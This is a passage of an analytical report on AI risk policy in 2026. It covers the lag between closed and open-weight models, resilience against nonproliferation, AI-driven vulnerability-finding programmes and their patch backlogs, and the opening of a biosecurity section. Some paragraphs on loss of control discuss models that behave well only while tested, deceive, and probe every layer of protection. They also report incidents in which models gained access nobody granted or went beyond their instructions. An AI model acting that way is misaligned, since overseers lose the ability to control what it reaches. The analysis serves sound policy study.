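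Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. The first is to delay the spread of the capability, for instance by keeping new models private for a time. The second is to forecast better, because preparation can begin as soon as people can clearly see a capability coming. She thought that point had already been reached in 2025 for the ability to help novices create known pathogens. OpenAI had by then reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help.

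The buffer matters because a better model protects nobody until someone has built it into a product and an organisation has adopted the product, and attackers can skip most of that work. Some people think the buffer matters less than whether defenders stay ahead, since the newest model could always protect against attacks by older ones, and Toner accepts this in part.

### How long the buffer is

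The usual measure of the buffer is the time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Estimates from UK AISI and from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, differ by date and by subject:

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| UK AISI, tests during 2025 | Cyber capability | 6 to 10 months |
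| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

The Epoch figures come from summaries in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The four-month lag is an average since January 2026, and Epoch AI compares the capability gap to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

UK AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking a program apart, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On a 32-step network attack, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The longer test is closer to a real attack, but UK AISI has few tests of this kind and considers them weaker evidence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, interprets the difference in *Import AI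 465* (2026) as a sign that open-weight models sometimes generalise less well than their scores suggest.

The true lag could well be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If that holds for Epoch's general figure of four months, the true lag would be seven or eight months. UK AISI also warns that its result cannot be used to predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

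Other evidence points to a shorter lag. UK AISI did not try to get the best performance from the open-weight models, as a determined attacker would. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, beat two leading American models on a test of finding known vulnerabilities but trailed both on a test of turning flaws into working attacks. Z.ai reported these scores itself, and Epoch later estimated a lag of six to seven months for the same model, so the result on finding vulnerabilities probably overstates its ability.

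Developers of open-weight models can also extend the buffer by delaying release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. But two weeks adds little to a lag of several months.

Governments have begun to treat the problem as months away. On 22 June 2026 the heads of six cybersecurity agencies in the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They thought frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and wrote: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The warning contains no measurements, so it is an official judgement rather than another estimate of the lag. Its familiar advice is that organisations should disconnect systems that needn't be online, install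 updates faster, replace unsupported systems, limit who can reach important ones, and assume that some breaches will happen and rehearse for them.

### An illustrative schedule

Suppose a new frontier model can find flaws that earlier models missed, and vetted defenders get it on the day it appears. They need one month to find the flaws in a widely used program, its maintainers need three to release fixes, and its users need two to install them, for a total of six months. If an open-weight model can find the same flaws after four months, attackers have two months in which some users are still unprotected.

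| Situation | Find | Release fixes | Install | Total | Exposed, 4-month buffer | Exposed, 7-month buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic schedule | 1 month | 3 months | 2 months | 6 months | 2 months | None |
| Faster fixes | 1 month | 1 month | 2 months | 4 months | None | None |
| Slow installation | 1 month | 3 months | 12 months | 16 months | 12 months | 9 months |

The durations are invented, and some software gets fixed much faster. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, and Mozilla sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users in the browser's next major version. But Firefox has a professional security team and usually updates itself. A hospital may have to test an update on its medical equipment first, or may own equipment whose maker no longer supplies updates.

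The wait for users to install a fix is also more dangerous than the schedule suggests, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox fixes to Claude Mythos Preview, which built working attacks from eight of them. Until recently, few people had the expertise to do this. In late October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done something similar, for roughly $1,000 per attack, with Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. A longer buffer before the next model arrives would not protect users during this wait. They would have to install fixes faster, or maintainers would have to keep the details private until the update reached users.

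The schedule is also based on a single new model. If a more capable one arrived every four months and revealed new flaws each time, users on the basic schedule would be exposed for two of every four months. Their technicians would still be installing one set of fixes when defenders began work on the next.

Forecasting helps with only part of this. Nobody can use a model to find flaws before the model exists. But years before then, a water company can take its pumps off the public internet, set its computers to update automatically and test its backups. Society is most likely to meet the deadline with measures like these, which work against flaws nobody has found yet.

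### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

Toner would still delay some capabilities for a while. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject nonproliferation and make resilience the centre of AI policy. They use the term "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on open weights.

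Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that such policies can last. Making a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, whereas the knowledge needed to train a capable AI model is already public and the cost is small for a state. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they estimate that capabilities become publicly available at most a few months after they reach the frontier. They argue that if restrictions delay public access by only a few months, the urgent task is to prepare for the restrictions to end.

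They also consider nonproliferation brittle, since one theft or one much cheaper way to train a model could defeat it. Restrictions could also leave only a few companies in the market, so that many products would depend on one model and share its weaknesses. Similarly, worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

They also argue that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and experts disagree deeply about catastrophic risks from AI. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and later administrations removed most of those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

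Proponents of resilience cite earlier tools for finding vulnerabilities as evidence that it works. Fuzzers, which bombard a program with unexpected inputs to see what breaks it, have long searched for flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download one. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. Proponents acknowledge that such transitions can be rough. When computer worms first appeared, teenagers could bring down major websites.

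The precedent is weaker for the models of 2026. A fuzzer finds a flaw, but people still have to do most of the skilled work of building an attack. The Firefox results suggest that AI models can do much of that work too. Defenders still have better access, but a shortage of experts no longer limits attackers.

Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation for the neglect of resilience also gives reason to doubt that society will prepare in time. Resilience requires legislatures to allocate money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies to act. Restricting a few AI companies can take a single executive decision, and it puts the burden on those who created the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather repair ordinary policymaking than bypass it. But it is much easier to defend the claim that society can prepare in time than the claim that it will, because the deadline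 is a few months away and they describe the federal government as sclerotic.

### Harm that cannot be undone

The strongest opposition to this strategy comes from people who worry about irreversible harms. An online shop may be able to tolerate two months of exposure, but if the delayed protection is against an engineered pandemic, a single attack in those two months could be catastrophic.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that resilience includes action taken before any harm occurs, such as controls on dangerous materials and equipment. This is true, but such protection has to be ready by the time the capability spreads. They also cautiously support open model releases, because these promote competition and give defenders wide access to AI. They admit that such releases might make a superintelligent system harder to control and say that governments should be prepared to change course, but governments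 could only stop future releases, not reverse earlier ones.

Toner replies that adaptation is a better use of effort than trying to restrict AI permanently, which she expects to fail. She does not promise that adaptation will prevent catastrophe either. She writes "I don't particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical upheaval.

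The objection is more serious for *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers and users, who cannot stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic cases as speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They argue that organisations give an AI system important responsibilities only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. They also expect protections against misuse, such as well-secured infrastructure, to work against a misaligned system.

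But a system that behaved well only while people were testing it would pass the early trials. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, which they treat as an engineering problem. A system more capable than its overseers could also search for weaknesses in every layer of protection at once. In the July 2026 breach, models obtained access that nobody had decided to give them, so extending trust gradually did not limit what they could reach. Outsiders were able to respond, though, and those models were far from superintelligent, so the incident is poor evidence about a system that people could not counter.

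The adaptation buffer does not help with this risk. The buffer is the time between the first frontier model with a capability and the later models that spread it, so there is no buffer if the first model is itself the danger. Toner says her argument does not cover AI takeover, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

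### Slowing the frontier

If preparation takes six months and the buffer lasts four, slowing AI development could lengthen the buffer, depending on who slows down. Suppose a closed developer would reach a dangerous capability in January and open-weight developers would follow in May. If the closed developer waits until March and the others carry on as before, the buffer shrinks from four months to two, because defenders get the capability later and attackers still get it in May.

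The result changes if the followers depend on the leader. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links that model's weakness in hacking to allegations that its developer relied on distillation, which means training a model on another's outputs. If the leader's model is delayed from January to March, models developed this way might be delayed from May to July. The buffer would still be four months, but everyone would have two more months to improve backups and replace old equipment. New sets of flaws would also arrive less often. If a new model came every eight months instead of every four, the users in the schedule above would be exposed a quarter of the time instead of half.

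Delaying only the spread of a capability lengthens the buffer more directly. Developers can protect their models from theft, and open-weight developers can wait longer before they release weights. In the basic schedule, a two-month delay would be enough. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that nonproliferation delays the spread of a capability by a few months at most. That estimate supports a short delay better than they suggest, provided that defenders use the time. They accept a version of this argument, since they say that testing models before release could give defenders longer to prepare.

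Policy in 2026 did not fit this reasoning well. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework provided for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but apparently not of open-weight ones. A review that delayed only closed models would shorten the buffer unless defenders had access in the meantime. A limit on all developers would avoid this problem. OpenAI later proposed capability thresholds, which would also avoid it if governments could enforce them everywhere. Governments could enforce limits more easily on new frontier models than on old capabilities, because only new frontier models need enormous computing clusters. Toner therefore thinks export controls on chips could help limit who trains frontier models, even though they can't stop individuals from getting a few chips.

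### Which premises hold for which risks

Safeguards can fail for any of these risks. The other premises vary:

| Risk | Spread to weaker safeguards | Harm no developer sees | Restrictions cost good uses | Protection in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on software | Yes, within months | Often | Yes, though trusted access reduces the cost | Likely for software that updates itself, unlikely for old systems |
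| Fraud by email | Yes, already | Yes | Yes, since ordinary emails need the same skill | Partly, through existing filters and training |
| Biological attack | Probably, but the cyber figures do not measure it | Less often, since an attacker also needs materials | Yes, in medicine and biology | Uncertain, and lateness could be disastrous |
| Job losses and weaker institutions | Matters little, since careful developers' products contribute too | Yes | Yes | Possible, but the causes are hard to trace |
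| Loss of control | Adds to the risk, but the first model could be enough | Possibly | Yes | Not through a buffer |

The argument is strongest for cyberattacks and fraud, where capabilities have visibly spread and most victims can recover. For biological attacks, the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* observes that models running on local hardware have removed the chance to detect misuse or enforce safeguards. This makes protection outside the laboratory necessary, but no quicker to build. For loss of control, society would depend mainly on developers to align their models, test them before they can act freely, and stop if the tests go badly, but it would still need resilience as a fallback.

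## Defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks

A software flaw endangers an organisation until the organisation installs a fix. Someone must first find the flaw, confirm it is real, and write and release the fix. AI has made finding flaws much faster but has done far less to speed up installing fixes. The large defence programmes of 2026 mostly began with finding flaws, so their value depends on whether people can keep up with the later steps.

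### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

A model looks for flaws by reading a program's code, guessing where it might mishandle an input and testing the guess. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that several companies with early access to Claude Mythos Preview said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. One of them, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 of high or critical severity.

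Confirming a flaw takes longer, because someone has to reproduce it, judge how much damage it could do and check that nobody has already fixed it. AI can do part of this, but Anthropic also has six outside security firms check some of the flaws it finds in other people's software. According to Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by 2 November 2026. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% of those to be real. Anthropic calls human review the bottleneck. It had reported 1,862 findings to maintainers after such a review and another 3,225 without one, in some cases because the maintainers asked for unchecked reports. Some of the unreviewed findings may therefore be false alarms.

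A real bug can still be useless to an attacker, and the firms count bugs as valid even if the maintainers are unlikely to fix them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) describes five findings that Mythos reported in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a vulnerability. One project is weak evidence about others, but these results show why maintainers don't simply accept the reports.

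A model can write a fix in minutes, but a maintainer needs much longer because they have to make sure the change breaks nothing else. High- and critical-severity bugs that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers already swamped by poor AI-generated bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to report more slowly. Anthropic's business customers moved faster, using another of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these companies fixing their own code, which meant they did not have to coordinate with volunteers.

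The maintainer then releases the fix. By convention, whoever found the flaw keeps the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner, so users have time to update. The delay protects users less than it used to, because AI can help an attacker work out the flaw from the patch.

Each organisation that runs the software has to install updates separately. A browser can update itself overnight, but a water utility may have to test the update on a spare controller, wait until it can safely stop a pump, and find a technician to do the work. AI can help the technician decide which updates matter most, but it can't supply spare controllers or more technicians. Faster work on the earlier steps also gives technicians more updates to install. For example, the security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times the usual number of patches into one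 release after it began using Mythos Preview.

Small organisations used to be partly protected because they were too unimportant to take up a skilled attacker's time. Cheap AI weakens that protection. Suppose 1,000 utilities use the same flawed product and 95% of them install the fix within a month. An attacker whose software can try all 1,000 will still find the 50 that haven't.

Much of what would help these organisations is old advice. Toby Murray, in *Spy agencies say AI can help combat AI cyber risks*, argues that defenders can no longer wait weeks to install patches, but should first know what they own, which of it is exposed and how they would respond to a breach. Without those basics, he writes, defenders are using "a robot guard dog to defend an unlocked door". Anthropic also recommends measures that do not depend on any one patch, such as a second login step, safer default settings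 and detailed logs.

### What models can do in attack

UK AISI measures attack skills on "cyber ranges", simulated networks where a model has to link many steps into one attack. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step range, "The Last Ones", in two of ten attempts, and the later GPT-5.6 Sol in seven of ten. The open-weight model Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten.

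Ten attempts are a small sample, so the exact rates are uncertain, but simpler tests show the same trend. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on "capture the flag" challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later. In these challenges, the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve hidden text. Neither kind of test measures how often a model would succeed against a well-run company whose staff notice and respond.

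### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain software that many others depend on. A fix to shared code can protect everyone who uses it, so a small number of partners could in principle protect billions of people. Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in credits for its models and about $4 million for open-source security, according to Value the Markets' *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic later extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

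By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic did not say how many the partners had fixed. It withholds most details until users have installed the patches, which is reasonable for safety but makes the total hard to check. Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objects to being asked to take the company's word. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. UK AISI's results do not settle that question, because they show that Mythos was ahead at carrying out long attacks, which is a different skill.

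Outsiders can follow the open-source work more closely. On a mailing list for open-source security, Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the dashboard's totals for 22 May, which can be compared with those for November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
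| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Over these 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week, and maintainers patched about 23. If Anthropic stopped reporting flaws and maintainers kept the same pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog.

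Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May. Most reports were still within the usual 90-day window, some maintainers had fixed flaws without announcing it, and the people who fix open-source software were overloaded. The first reason no longer explains much, because by November all 1,596 flaws reported before 22 May were well past 90 days. Even if all 629 known patches were for those flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. The true figure may be higher because of unannounced fixes, or lower because many of the patches were surely for later reports.

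The data also have problems. In September, Garrity of VulnCheck compared Anthropic's dashboard with its detailed ledger. The dashboard counted 421 patched findings, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so Garrity has a commercial interest in the subject, but he worked from Anthropic's own records. If the maintainers are right about severity, a good part of the backlog is less urgent than the headline figures suggest.

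He also found 18 flaws that someone had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Such duplication wastes scarce reviewing time, and he expects more of it as findings wait in the queue. A long queue is also dangerous because an attacker with a similar model may find the same flaw while the report waits.

### Trusted access and Daybreak

OpenAI built its programme around vetting users. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot on 5 February, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity automatically, while organisations that wanted more permissive models needed a partnership with OpenAI. In April the company added further tiers and a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests from vetted users. It can also analyse compiled programs without their source code, which helps defenders study malware or products whose makers have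 gone out of business. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI credited Codex Security, its tool for finding and repairing flaws, with contributing to fixes for over 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. This figure isn't comparable to Anthropic's smaller count of open-source patches, because companies can repair their own code more quickly.

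As CyberScoop reported, OpenAI brought its tools together as Daybreak in May, with three levels of access. On 10 August, OpenAI replaced these with two tiers for approved defenders, as described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). *Daybreak Blue* provides OpenAI's general models for common defensive work, such as examining suspicious activity. *Daybreak Red* provides specialised models for work that looks much more like an attack, such as breaking into a client's system with permission to find its weak points.

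Vetted users accept obligations in return. According to TechInformed, OpenAI's plan lists identity checks, legal declarations, minimum security standards, abuse reporting and monitoring, which become stricter as the model becomes more capable or permissive. If OpenAI detects abuse, it can block requests, reduce the user's quota, demand a new login or remove access. Users may also have to give up "zero data retention", under which OpenAI keeps no record of their requests. That may be difficult for a bank or a hospital with confidential code.

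Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes two newer Daybreak tools. Red Team examines an application's code, investigates ways to attack it and confirms which flaws are real. Defense Factory traces a confirmed flaw through the code and drafts a patch. An engineer reviews and tests the patch, then decides whether to accept it. Red Team can then repeat the attack to see whether the patch stops it. The tools automate much of the work up to the release of a fix, but the organisations that use the software must still install it themselves.

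### The billion dollars for frontline defenders

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to organisations that provide essential services but can't afford much security. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) says the company aims for these organisations to use the $1 billion within six months. The initiative starts in the United States and prioritises water and electricity companies, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers.

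The billion-dollar commitment is for subsidised access to OpenAI's own products, along with training, technical help and partnerships. A town could not spend it on a technician or a new pump controller, so a small utility could use the credits to find fifty flaws in its old code and still have nobody to fix them.

OpenAI partly recognises this problem and is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which gives thousands of American public bodies threat warnings and help with incidents. An initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders will receive Daybreak access, guided training and hands-on help. They are meant to learn to check and rank findings and coordinate repairs. MS-ISAC could then repeat the approach with other members, which include schools and public hospitals. This pilot comes closer than any other part of the commitment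 to addressing the installation problem, but its effect will depend on how much of the hands-on help continues after the first group.

Partner companies also offer more than 35 products and services that include Daybreak's models. These could help a small organisation more than direct access to the models would. A town that pays a security company to manage its computers does not need staff who can operate a cyber model, and one such company can install fixes for hundreds of towns.

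OpenAI set a small precedent after attacks on American water systems, when it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with access and technical help. It says teams used the support to develop patches and confirm fixes while water service continued, but it does not say how many utilities took part or how many flaws they fixed.

### Results reported since October

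OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a few Daybreak Red customers on 5 November. Its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. They had also developed working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. OpenAI had reported 304 critical Linux findings to the maintainers, with proposed patches.

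The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* puts the cost of the Linux work at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each of the 948 flaws. This is cheap for a company that wants to repair its software, and an attacker who needs only one usable flaw would pay even less.

Reports differ on how many of these flaws have been fixed. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, says OpenAI reported all of them and the owners patched them. A Reuters report carried by NDTV says Mozilla had begun to release fixes, but mentions only proposed patches for Linux. The second account is safer to rely on, since a proposed patch still needs a maintainer's approval.

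European agencies had smaller but more complete results. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and that all four have published fixes. Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, found six vulnerabilities in the operating system of MikroTik, a maker of network routers. Its researchers directed the models and tested each finding on real equipment. MikroTik released fixes, which router owners still have to install, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already seen. This is unusually good evidence because it links AI-assisted work to a defence against actual attackers.

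ENISA and its sister organisation CERT-EU also tested several frontier models on 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws the models reported and confirmed 95% as genuine. This is close to the rate from Anthropic's reviewers, and it comes from the people responsible for the code, so curl's experience may be unusual.

The figures for money, access and repairs give quite different impressions of how far each programme has come:

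| Programme | Money pledged | Access granted | Repairs reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, partners' own software | Up to $100 million in credits | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more | No total published |
| Anthropic's open-source scanning | About $4 million for open-source security | Anthropic runs the scans itself | 629 of 5,087 reported flaws by 2 November |
| Daybreak | $1 billion in subsidised access and support | 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by 3 September | Four flaws from ENISA and six from CERT Polska; fixes for Firefox under way |

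The Daybreak row understates what its customers have done, since most companies do not announce the flaws they repair in their own systems. OpenAI also reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) in a month. This figure measures how much text the models processed, not how many systems are safer.

None of the repair figures measures whether users have installed the patches. Anthropic warns that a patch on its dashboard may not be widely installed, and OpenAI has written that vulnerability reports "do not protect anyone" on their own. To count protected organisations, somebody would have to scan their systems or ask them. MS-ISAC is well placed to do this for public bodies in the United States.

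### Broad or narrow access

OpenAI and Anthropic drew different conclusions from the same danger. OpenAI argues that because software is everywhere, the best defensive tools should not belong to a few companies. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) calls for broad access that increases with trust, validation and safeguards. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that the company wants everyone to have defensive tools, with the strictest checks for the most capable systems.

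Anthropic wrote in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. If that was right, a wider release would have helped attackers before most defenders had learned to use the model. Anthropic therefore gave access first to the organisations whose fixes would protect the most people, and planned to release such models generally once it had better safeguards.

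Broad access depends on vetting, but a criminal can steal a verified account or invent a plausible security company, and both are easier to miss when there are more approved users. Monitoring can catch some of this, but it may not reveal whether a system's owner permitted a test. Even an honest user can cause damage if the model goes beyond its instructions, as OpenAI's own models did in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI responded by giving GPT-6 Cyber additional monitoring and training it on a simulation of that incident.

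Narrow access leaves out the people who most need help. The largest software companies already have security teams, while a maintainer working alone may have no security support. It also makes the chosen defenders dependent on one supplier. Murray recounts that in June 2026 the US government caused Anthropic to block access to its Mythos and Fable models over fears that foreign adversaries might use them against government systems. A defender that relied on one of those models would have lost access as suddenly as any attacker.

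Some vetted researchers told TechCrunch, according to The Vanguard USA, that even OpenAI's access is too narrow, because the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage to attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The minimum security standards make stolen accounts less likely, but they could also exclude organisations with weak security, the kind the billion dollars is meant to reach. Access through a competent service provider would avoid this problem.

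Anthropic's and OpenAI's practices are more alike than their arguments. Both companies give access in tiers, and they differ mainly in how many people they admit to the top tier and how soon. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets professionals use its public models without some of the usual restrictions. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to a few customers first and planned to extend it to the rest of Daybreak Red over several weeks.

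On balance, there is a good case for initially limiting access to the most capable new models to a small group, provided that the period is short and the group includes the maintainers of widely used software, whose fixes also protect people who will never qualify for access. The case weakens every month as open-weight models catch up, because the restriction then limits only the people who choose to comply with it.

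### The open letter and the federal clearinghouse

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. The warning came in a letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which addresses four groups.

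It recommends that every organisation treat cyber defence as an ongoing emergency, with only critical operations taking priority. Organisations should fix the worst weaknesses first, use cheaper models for broad checks and save the most capable ones for hard problems. Where an organisation cannot patch a system without interrupting an essential service, it should put other protections around the system and check that they work. A hospital could, for instance, move an old scanner to a separate part of its network.

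Security companies should help critical services install tools and verify fixes. They should measure progress by how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. These would be better measures than the number of flaws found, and they are missing from the programmes' published results. Governments should pay for defence in services that lack money or staff, expand trusted access and impose consequences on attackers. AI companies should provide models, funding and practical help, and make AI agents' actions traceable to someone accountable.

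The letter sets no deadlines, sums or penalties. OpenAI's list of signatories consists mostly of technology, security and financial companies, many of which sell the products that the letter recommends. It includes the Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC, but no hospital or water utility. The organisations expected to do the hardest work had therefore not publicly agreed that they could do it, although this does not make the advice wrong.

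The US government had already begun to coordinate repairs. The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* reports that Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, creates an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the discovery and patching of vulnerabilities. The order also promotes defensive AI for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

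A clearinghouse could address some of the problems shown in Anthropic's data. If Anthropic, OpenAI and a university all find the same flaw, a central body can combine their reports and send the maintainer a single request. It can also prioritize a flaw that endangers power stations over one that crashes a drawing program. But a central list of unpatched flaws would be extremely valuable to a thief or a foreign intelligence service, so it would need better protection than most of the systems it covers. Better sorting also would not give maintainers more time to write and test fixes.

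### What the October blueprint would require

OpenAI's blueprint of 21 October 2026 goes beyond the letter by proposing that governments legally require four groups to secure the systems they control: developers of frontier models, "inference providers" that host and run models, "deployers" that offer models or AI applications to the public, and users. Governments would also help modernise cyber defences and strengthen public institutions. The blueprint cites the Hugging Face breach as a reason for stronger standards across the industry.

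Developers, hosting companies, deployers and users each control different safeguards. A developer can test its models in an isolated environment. A hosting company can see unusual activity on its machines, even when it comes from an open-weight model that the developer cannot control. A company that deploys an AI agent can limit which files and accounts the agent may use, and a user can apply updates and protect passwords. Duties on hosts would be especially useful for open-weight models, though they would not affect a criminal who runs one on private hardware.

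The proposal also marks a change from OpenAI's November 2025 essay, since the blueprint accepts that some protection has to be compulsory.

Duties on users are the most difficult to design. A law could require every water utility to install critical patches within two weeks, but a utility with two technicians would struggle to comply and would then face legal trouble while its systems remained vulnerable. The blueprint names underfunded maintenance and recovery among the failings that governments should address. Unless the duty comes with funding, the weakest organisations will mostly produce better compliance paperwork without becoming much more secure.

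### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The *offence-defence balance* describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more at a given cost. In the short run, AI probably helps attackers more. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), written by ten Estonian experts from government, industry and a university, reports that the time between a flaw becoming public and its first use in an attack has fallen from months to days, and sometimes hours. Attackers need only one working flaw and can tolerate many failed attempts, while defenders have to complete every step up to installing a fix without interrupting the service they protect.

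In the longer term, the balance could favour defenders. Anthropic expects that developers will eventually use models like Mythos to catch bugs before they release their software. It regards the present as a dangerous interim, in which people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly. Defenders have one lasting advantage, because they can examine new code before attackers see it.

If a program contains 1,000 flaws, its maintainers fix 30 a month, and new code adds 20 a month, the total falls by 10 a month and clearing the flaws takes 100 months. If the developers check new code with AI and add only 5 flaws a month, it takes 40 months. If the maintainers can also fix 105 a month, it takes 10 months. Once the maintainers have a backlog, finding flaws faster doesn't shorten these times, and it makes the wait more dangerous if attackers can find the same flaws.

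Defenders therefore gain only if developers check code, including the growing amount that AI writes, before releasing it; maintainers get enough help to reduce their backlogs; and users install fixes or replace equipment that can no longer receive them. Better models do not guarantee any of this. AI could help defenders at companies with modern software while helping attackers everywhere else.

Raieste and colleagues doubt that a small country can win by matching attackers' spending. They recommend that it decide which services must never fail, set enforceable minimum standards for everyone else, and automate defence within the law. They expect some attacks to succeed, so they aim to keep any attack from being decisive. Estonia has worked this way since a national-scale cyberattack in 2007, and the approach suits organisations that will still be running old, unpatched systems when the next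 AI model arrives.

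## Defence against AI-enabled biological threats

A software company can send one fix to millions of computers overnight, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and test. Factories then have to make it, and each person has to agree to take it. A contagious pathogen can also keep spreading after getting past every barrier just once. If infections double every four days, 100 infections become 12,800 in four weeks. Most cyberattacks, by contrast, harm one organisation at a time, so stopping half of them prevents roughly half the damage.

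Someone who wants to make a pathogen needs materials, equipment and practical skill, however good the AI's advice is. This gives defenders an advantage they lack against hackers, who can carry out an entire attack on a computer. Some protections therefore work by controlling physical supplies, a form of avoidance. Most of the rest limit how far an outbreak spreads, and much of this protection has to be in place before it begins.

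### Screening DNA orders

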